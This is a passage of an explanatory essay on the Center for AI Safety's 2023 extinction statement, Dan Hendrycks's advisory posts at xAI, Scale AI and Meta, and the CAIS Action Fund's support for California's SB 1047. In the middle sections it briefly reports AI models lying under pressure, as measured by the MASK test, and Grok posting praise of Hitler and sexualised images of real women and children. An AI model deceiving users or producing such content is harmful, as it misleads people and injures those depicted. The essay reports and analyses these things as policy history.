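# The Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement and its cooperation with AI companies

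## The extinction statement of May 2023 and the case for enlisting lab leaders

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence and campaigns to reduce them. On 30 May 2023 it published a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Over the next three years CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised AI companies while the organisation's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored a California bill to regulate them. In November 2026 he gave up the advisory posts, called for a pause in training the most advanced models and led a public statement against Anthropic. His record bears on a dispute among people who worry about AI over whether working with the companies makes them safer or mostly makes them look responsible.

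Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022, after Hendrycks completed a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. It had more than a dozen employees in 2023, according to *Time*. CAIS's year-end review, *AISN #28* (2023), divided its work into research, advocacy and "field-building", or making it easier for other people to work on safety. For example, it gave around 200 researchers free access to a computing cluster and hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months. Its researchers were also helping OpenAI and Meta red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to see how they fail.

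OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they objected to OpenAI's direction.

### From a pause letter to 22 words

In March 2023, two months before the CAIS statement, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, warning of "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems. Few of them came from the leading labs. Elon Musk's name made the headlines, as in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023).

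Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign the institute's letter. Two months later, Meyer (2023) recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman's stated reason was its lack of "technical nuance about where we need the pause". When a reporter pressed the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, on whether AI might kill everyone, she and others in the briefing room chuckled, according to The Independent. She added that the White House had seen the letter and already had a "comprehensive blueprint in place".

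CAIS took almost the opposite approach to drafting. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter, reasoning that more people could agree to it. The final statement was 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contained no call for a pause or a law, no deadline, and no mention of who should reduce the risk.

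Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list would dilute the message. The sentence needed the support of experts who disagreed about the exact danger and how to address it. Meyer reported him saying that with a longer text, "people might object to small details". Policies could come later, and he hoped the statement would prompt people to think about them.

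The May statement did not mention the race between labs, which is odd given Hendrycks's own views. He told Time later in 2023 that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor". The March letter had made the race one of its main arguments. But it is hard to see how the three chief executives could have signed a sentence that described their own conduct as the main problem.

CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had quit Google that month to speak freely about the technology. According to Roose, it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed. VentureBeat reported that summer that Musk had "played a key role in convincing AI leaders to sign", but did not specify whom he approached or how. Musk's own name was not on the statement at its launch. CAIS confirmed each signature by email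 or through personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by launch day. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and CAIS pointed out in its press release that nobody from Meta's leadership had. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. The count had passed 500 by the time the magazine Time profiled Hendrycks as safety adviser to Musk's new company, xAI.

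### Why the builders' names mattered

*Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety's web page carrying the sentence and its signatories, gives two purposes. CAIS wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, which people had found hard to do, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hundred researchers can each be privately afraid and assume that the other ninety-nine would laugh. A public list of names lets them see that others share their fear, although it contains no new information about AI.

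Hendrycks thought this was roughly the state of the field. He told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". CAIS said in its announcement on the online forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that it hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can state in public and still be taken seriously.

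Professors alone would have been enough for that purpose, but the lab leaders also made the warning harder to dismiss. Critics can say that an outsider who warns of extinction doesn't understand the technology, but nobody can say that of Hassabis or Amodei. A manufacturer's warning about its own product also looks like an admission against interest, which people tend to believe. If the people building the technology say the risk is real, a civil servant or a member of parliament can raise it without embarrassment, and a government that ignores it has to explain why it knows better than they do.

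That reasoning fails if talk of terrifying power helps sell the product, because then the admission isn't against the lab leaders' interest. Even if the reasoning holds, it shows only that a government has to respond. The statement contains no policy, so it leaves the choice of response entirely open.

### London, Washington and Brussels

The British government's response is the best evidence for the strategy. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), published the day after the statement, described a government that was "keenly light touch" and had committed itself in March to a "pro-innovation" approach. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, still reposted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). In October he read the statement out in a speech at the Royal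 Society. He then drew the conclusion CAIS needed, that when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously ..." (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park the following week. CAIS had advised on the summit's scientific programme. Sunak said companies should not be left "marking their own homework". He also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and that the risk was nothing to lose sleep over for now. The institute would depend on access that the companies gave voluntarily.

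It is less clear how much of this the statement caused. Six days before it came out, Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in person. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks up to and including "existential threats", and that a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding already existed. The three men had access to the prime minister without any help from CAIS. The statement gave him a sentence he could quote and the names of hundreds of other signatories.

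The evidence that the statement influenced Washington is weaker than CAIS made it sound. In its newsletter a week after the launch, CAIS contrasted Jean-Pierre's earlier laughter with a new federal research plan that called for work on "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The contrast is real, but the statement can hardly have put that phrase in the plan, because no administration writes a national research plan in a week. In its year-end review, CAIS went further and claimed that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". Its American evidence was Jean-Pierre's reply to a question about the statement, in which she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said "we must first mitigate its risks". The reply was more respectful than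 her earlier laughter, but it didn't mention extinction, and a press secretary might say the same about almost any technology.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023). She used it to urge legislators to quickly adopt the AI Act, a law that the Commission had proposed two years before. She also proposed a global panel on AI that would include technology companies and be modelled on the scientific body that advises governments about climate change. Sunak proposed a similar panel a month later.

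Within five months the 22-word sentence had travelled from a nonprofit's website into speeches by the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission. *Big bang, low bar*, a later journal article on how societies assess risk, lists the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament among the surprising places where existential risk had come up. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, wrote in its annual report for 2023 that policymakers had awakened "quite abruptly", and it cited the British summit, an unusually extensive American executive order and the progress of the AI Act. But nobody can separate the statement's influence from that of other events in the same few months. ChatGPT had reached millions of people, GPT-4 had come out, the March letter had circulated and Hinton had resigned.

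Opinion polls offer even less evidence that the statement had an effect. CAIS's press release launching the statement cited a survey in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, so the public already held that view. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews the wider polling and finds that concern about AI consistently outweighs excitement, with many people feeling both equally when a survey lets them say so. Concern was also a poor predictor of action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that communication built around existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization", and that people respond more to nearer troubles such as losing a job. Several of them work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have a professional interest in the question, though no obvious reason to want that answer.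 The statement affected what officials were willing to say, but there is little sign that it influenced the public.

### Did it crowd out present harms?

Critics responded to the statement within hours. Their most common complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" done by corporations in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the computer in the *Terminator* films. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, told VentureBeat, "It's sucking the air out of the room." Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought that repeated talk of extinction was teaching people to count only threats to civilisation as a whole. The journal *Nature* published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

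Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and CAIS called it crucial in its press release to address harms that people already feel. CAIS made a more useful point in its newsletter, that the same rules often address both present harms and catastrophic risks. It endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, which is known for its work on present harms. One would make developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause, whether copyright infringement or help with a chemical weapon. Another would guarantee that a person can override an automated decision. The statement's signatories also included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who had as much reason as anyone to fear that another emergency would compete with his own cause.

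Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines, either about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those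 outcomes were and how much they would matter.

As one would expect, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first study, and the smaller rise in the third could have been chance. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

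The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the studies show no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

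The experiments do not settle Cho's complaint, however, because they measured what individuals felt just after reading five headlines, not how legislators, editors or funders divided their time. A reader can become more concerned about present and long-term risks at once, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only so many front pages. Hoes herself stated the finding modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

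### Marketing, regulation and the price of a signature

Other critics attacked the signatories' motives. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the charge when the statement appeared. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people".

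If Merchant is right, the executives' admission wasn't against their own interests, and their signatures are much weaker evidence than CAIS supposed. But his charge doesn't apply to most of the signatories. Hinton had left his employer so that he could speak, and signatories such as a climate scientist and a former president of Estonia weren't selling chatbots. Meta had the same product to advertise but didn't take part. Altman quite possibly both believed the statement and found it good for business, in which case his signature is weak evidence about the risk, while Hinton's and Bengio's are still strong evidence.

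The suspicion about regulation was more specific. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for rules. The Los Angeles Times compared the campaign to the strategy of social media companies, which asked for regulation and then took part when lawmakers wrote it. The worry had some basis. Altman had told the Senate two weeks earlier that AI needed government intervention, and he favoured a licence for makers of the largest models, which costs an established company little and may keep a newcomer out.

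CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding. That summer, VentureBeat reported that more than 90 percent of it came through Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. So the labs were not paying for the campaign, but they did have ties to its funders. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was among Anthropic's early backers. None of this shows that anyone designed the statement to produce favourable rules, and a text that names no rule is poorly suited to that purpose. The signatories' responses to a California bill in 2024 are more informative on this question than their motives in 2023.

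The remaining objection is that the lab leaders gave up nothing by signing. Meyer thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei, since the statement advertised the power of their technology "while avoiding any concrete actions" that might limit them later. Natasha Lomas, a reporter whom Salon quoted, argued that the pause proposed in March would have put OpenAI's lead at risk, while a general appeal to policymakers did not. The general form of this legitimacy criticism is that such cooperation immediately gives a company the standing of a responsible actor without binding it to anything.

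Hendrycks defended the statement's lack of demands by arguing that broad support required compromise and that demands would have driven signatories away. The March letter, which made a clear demand and lacked the lab leaders' signatures, supports his argument. Signing can also have consequences later. The executives had said publicly that their product might kill everyone, so they could hardly complain when Sunak cited their words as grounds for testing their models. A later Capital Brief column, *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, describes them as baffled that the public had taken them at their word. But such consequences arise only if somebody else imposes them, and Sunak, who had more leverage than anyone else who quoted the statement, asked the companies for voluntary access.

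CAIS still criticised the signatories' companies after collecting the signatures. In its newsletter a week after the launch, it rebuked Microsoft's chief executive for celebrating an AI race while the company's Bing chatbot threatened users. It also rebuked OpenAI for connecting ChatGPT to email and online shopping days after the head of its alignment team had warned against haste. Altman and Microsoft's Kevin Scott had both just signed the statement, but neither had promised to do anything differently.

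## Hendrycks as adviser to xAI, Scale AI and Meta, 2023 to 2026

Musk launched the frontier lab xAI on 12 July 2023, six weeks after CAIS published the extinction statement. Fortune (2023) reported that day that xAI's website named Hendrycks as an adviser. Around the time of the statement, CAIS had warned in its newsletter that a new AI company from Musk would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time and attention for safety.

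According to Time, Hendrycks's recruitment began when he emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company intended to approach safety. He did not meet Musk until late in the process. He brought up competitive pressure at that first meeting, and by his account Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race."

Hendrycks did not withdraw the newsletter's warning when he joined xAI. He reasoned that Musk's money would make it a "top-tier" AI company with or without him, and he would rather be there advising on how to make its systems as safe as possible. He hoped that governments or international institutions would deal with the competition. He also thought that the companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction" from a worse danger, an arms race between militaries. He gave that race an 80 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill most or all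 of humanity.

### The terms

xAI paid Hendrycks one dollar a year and gave him no equity, an arrangement that he said was meant to avoid conflicts of interest. He continued to run CAIS. The terms had not changed by April 2025, when SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's biography for a conference in Singapore, described the role as one he held independently.

In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. He and Scale had already worked together for a year on research and on evaluating models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him as saying that Scale paid him $12 a year, though some biographies, including *Dan Hendrycks* on Kris Yotam's wiki, put the salary at one dollar, the same as at xAI. Again he had no equity.

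Much less is known about the Meta post, including its pay and duties. It was probably the last of the three, since the biographies in AI2050's *Community Perspective* and MATS's *Dan Hendrycks* mention xAI and Scale but not Meta. The most likely connection is Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, who became Meta's first chief AI officer in June 2025, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. This is only an inference, and the connection could instead have come through CAIS, which had been helping to red-team Meta's models since 2023. Hendrycks kept advising several AI companies until November 2026, when he gave up the posts hours before a conference panel that Constantin (2026) described in *DealBook AGI panel*.

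Hendrycks's token salaries gave him no direct financial reason to go easy on the companies. But he still had a reason to stay on good terms with Musk, because he could otherwise lose the ability to raise concerns with him directly.

An outside adviser has little power. He can see some plans before the public does, suggest tests and argue with the people in charge. He cannot delay a release, hire a safety team or make the company publish anything, and a duty of confidentiality may stop him from sharing what he learns. Even full-time safety staff have trouble. In an article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, Steven Adler, who led safety teams at OpenAI before resigning in 2024, described strong pressure inside commercial labs to deal with safety issues quickly. Some problems, he said, "you just can't handle on a just-in-time basis". An adviser who also runs a nonprofit is in a weaker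 position than those staff. His main leverage is the threat to resign in public, which he can carry out only once.

### Tests, an exam and a strategy paper

The best evidence that Hendrycks influenced xAI is in its risk framework, a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it will test for and the results it will accept before releasing a model. xAI and more than a dozen other companies had promised to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so Hendrycks can't take credit for the document's existence. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but didn't finish it until August.

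CAIS and Scale AI had developed two of the tests xAI chose, WMDP and MASK. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or mount a cyberattack. MASK measures how often a model lies when it is under pressure to do so. As xAI's safety adviser, Hendrycks probably influenced the choice, although both tests were public and any lab could have used them. xAI would accept a model that lied in just under half of the MASK test cases. This was a lenient standard, and if Hendrycks argued for a stricter one, xAI did not adopt it.

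*Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that Hendrycks created with Scale AI, came out in January 2025. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed its roughly 2,500 questions, which are at the edge of expert knowledge. The best models at the time answered fewer than one in ten correctly. Hendrycks and Scale had begun collecting questions before he became the company's adviser, so the joint work led to the advisory role.

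The exam is a concrete result of cooperation with a company, but it measures how capable a model is, not how safe. It can help governments track how fast AI is improving, and it also lets labs compare their models with competitors' models. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it advertised the model's score on the exam, which was higher than those of OpenAI's and Google's models.

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Wang and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no state could safely let a rival be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They therefore expected states to sabotage one another's projects, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and wanted governments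 to use the threat of sabotage to deter any bid for AI dominance. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to build up American chip manufacturing.

There is little evidence that this paper resulted from the advisory posts. Hendrycks had already told Time in 2023 that an arms race between militaries worried him more than the companies did. He was connected to Schmidt through AI2050, a programme of Schmidt's foundation, which made him a fellow in 2023 and supported his research on reading and steering what goes on inside AI models. In January 2025 Scale, the company run by his other co-author, Wang, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. Weeks later Wang put his name to the paper's warning against trying to win it outright. Hendrycks may have persuaded him, but as with the extinction statement,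 signing did not oblige Wang to run his company any differently.

### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which a lab describes the safety tests it ran on a model and what they found. The timing was bad. Days earlier an existing version of Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network X, had posted praise of Hitler.

Researchers at rival labs objected publicly, which was unusual. TechCrunch reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called its failure to publish a report "reckless". Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults too, but said they at least made some attempt to assess safety before release and document their findings. OpenAI and Google had recently released models of their own with a late report or none,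 but nobody disputed that xAI had not published a report.

Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had done "dangerous capability evaluations" on Grok 4, tests of whether a model could help someone do serious damage, for instance with a biological weapon. The company had not released the results, so his reply answered the charge that it had not assessed the model but not the charge that it had documented nothing. Adler told TechCrunch that publishing the results of such tests was standard practice and that "governments and the public deserve to know" how companies handle the risks.

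Hendrycks could say that the tests had taken place only because he had inside knowledge. Nobody outside the company could check how thorough the tests were or what they showed, so the public had to take the word of the company's own adviser, whose credibility came mostly from his work at CAIS.

xAI published a report on Grok 4 on 20 August, about six weeks after the release, together with the finished risk framework. Hendrycks may well have pushed for both. By then, though, its rivals had embarrassed the company, and it had signed the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice for AI developers, so it had other reasons to publish.

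A worse incident came around the turn of 2026, when users of X got Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which it then posted publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI restricted the feature only after the outcry. Foreseeing this misuse required no special expertise in catastrophic risk, and it was the kind of present harm that critics of the extinction statement had accused CAIS of neglecting.

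In spring 2026, xAI accepted some outside scrutiny by signing a voluntary agreement that lets the US Commerce Department test its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time, and xAI was catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had such arrangements. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in its AI Safety Index, where the company fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic came first with only a C+, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Hendrycks was linked to both xAI and Meta, so their moves in opposite directions are a reason not to judge his advice by the index.

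### A tacit endorsement?

Some people in AI safety had worried from the start about Hendrycks's role at xAI. On the field's forums, they pointed out that CAIS had chosen a name that made it sound like the field's headquarters and had just organised the field's best-known public statement. When the director of such an organisation advises a company, outsiders may conclude that the field approves of the company, even though nobody had asked the field. If xAI turned out to want only the appearance of safety, help from a body that seemed to represent the whole field would be more useful to it than help from an obscure academic.

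They also worried about neutrality. In 2023 many critics already suspected that warnings about extinction served the labs' interests. A campaigner with a post at a lab, even one paying a dollar a year, makes that suspicion easier to believe, and legislators cannot know whether the connection affects his judgement.

Musk's own safety plan did little to reassure them. According to VentureBeat, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", on the theory that it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. But even if people are more interesting than empty space, they may not be the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. It was unclear whether Hendrycks had advised on this plan. Sceptics asked why he couldn't advise xAI privately, or refer the company to someone who did not also speak for the field.

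The private option seems to me worse than it looks.

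## The CAIS Action Fund and California's AI bills, 2024 to 2026

While Hendrycks was advising xAI, CAIS's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, was trying to impose legal duties on xAI and its competitors. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office listed the bill's sponsors as the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group now called Encode.

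In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author. A sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill or adopts it early, helps draft and amend it, finds witnesses and supporters, and lobbies for votes. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, spoke publicly for SB 1047. The committee material on CalMatters' *SB 1047* includes CAIS's written argument for the bill. It quoted the extinction statement and noted that it had been signed by industry leaders, whose companies the bill would bind.

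The coalition grew well beyond AI researchers. By September it included the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). More than 4,000 people called the governor's office that month to ask him to sign. The sponsors also counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, without giving the poll question. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them, and safety testing is easy to favour when nobody mentions the downsides. The figure shows that the idea was popular, but it is weak evidence of how many voters would have defended the bill against its critics.

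### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. No model was that large when Wiener introduced the bill. The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

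The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from actions by a model that would be serious crimes if a person committed them; and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

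Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have explained how the developer would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have chosen the tests itself. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, show the full version to the state's attorney general on request and put senior staff in charge of following it.

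Developers also had to be able to promptly stop training the model and shut down every copy they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. They had to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have to test it and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

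The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, that meant up to about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could also seek damages, which might be far larger after a catastrophe. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers.

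The bill would have let employees report violations or dangerous models to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and barred their employers from stopping them or retaliating. Its definition of an employee included contractors and "unpaid advisors" who worked on the risk of critical harm, so it would quite possibly have covered Hendrycks at xAI. An adviser who saw something alarming could have told the state despite a confidentiality agreement, rather than having to either persuade the company privately or resign publicly.

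### The August amendments

The March version of the bill was stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes that version, which would have required a developer to determine before training whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify that finding under penalty of perjury. It would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certificates and issue standards.

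Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly in July that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to enforce honesty about safety plans but leave their content to the companies. It also wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that courts don't blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the manufacturer can't prevent the misuse, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse.

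Wiener accepted much of this in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. He also narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. But he kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the protection for contractors, and he moved the start of the annual audits two years earlier, to 2026.

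In return, the sponsors got a lukewarm letter from Anthropic (2024), which told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The amendments did not win over the rest of the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and beyond repair. Russell Wald of Stanford, who also still opposed it, thought the changes served to appease a couple of leading companies and ignored the concerns of universities and open-source developers. CAIS's 2026 charge that Anthropic had weakened safety bills has some basis here, although the sponsors themselves cited Anthropic's August letter as support.

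### A test of the 2023 signatures

On the day of Anthropic's letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies understood better than California's agencies did, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill".

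Google, Meta and Microsoft had also sent lawmakers long letters, and LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* quotes some of them. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that Musk announced his support for the bill on X.

| Company | Did its leader sign in 2023? | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
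| OpenAI | Yes, Altman | Opposed | The federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI) |
| Google | Yes, Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Opposed | California would become one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (LAist) |
| Anthropic | Yes, Amodei | Conditional support in July, cautiously favourable in August | The amended bill addressed real risks at a feasible cost (Anthropic) |
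| Meta | No | Opposed | The bill would deter innovation and open-source releases (LAist) |
| xAI | Musk had not signed at launch | Musk said California "should probably pass" it | "Risk to the public" (Hetzner) |

A leader's signature did not reliably predict the company's position on the bill. Of the three companies whose leaders had signed, two opposed the bill and one gave it qualified approval. Musk gave the clearest support of any lab head. Signatories without a company to protect were more consistent. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill from its introduction, and in August *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

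OpenAI had some grounds for preferring federal law. Wiener and Anthropic both agreed that Congress would be the better place to regulate AI, though Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time. But SB 1047 was milder than the licensing Altman had recommended to the Senate a year earlier, because developers didn't need the state's permission to train or release a model. The alternatives OpenAI offered to a state law were voluntary commitments, an executive order and federal bills that had not passed.

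Some people suspected that the executives signed the statement to obtain rules that would keep out smaller competitors. If so, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed SB 1047, because it applied only to models costing over $100 million. Their opposition to the bill makes this theory less plausible, but it strengthens the complaint that signing the statement committed them to nothing.

Many people inside the labs disagreed with their employers, and in September more than 120 current and former employees of frontier AI companies publicly asked Newsom to sign the bill. They risked more than Altman had by signing the extinction statement in 2023, and they were endorsing a particular law.

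### Open source, start-ups and Andrew Ng

Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, was among the bill's most prominent critics. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one was not. He wanted rules against specific abuses, such as pornographic deepfakes. Other critics also thought the law should regulate uses of AI, because a developer cannot foresee everything a customer will do with a general-purpose model. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". That doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about who should be responsible. Anthropic's comparison with the laptop is a better reply, at least for dangers that a developer can foresee and train a model to avoid.

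More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter, circulated by the incubator Y Combinator, warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". They also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But the bill's perjury clause punished lying to the state, and Wiener then removed it. Most start-ups would never spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill gave them no new duties.

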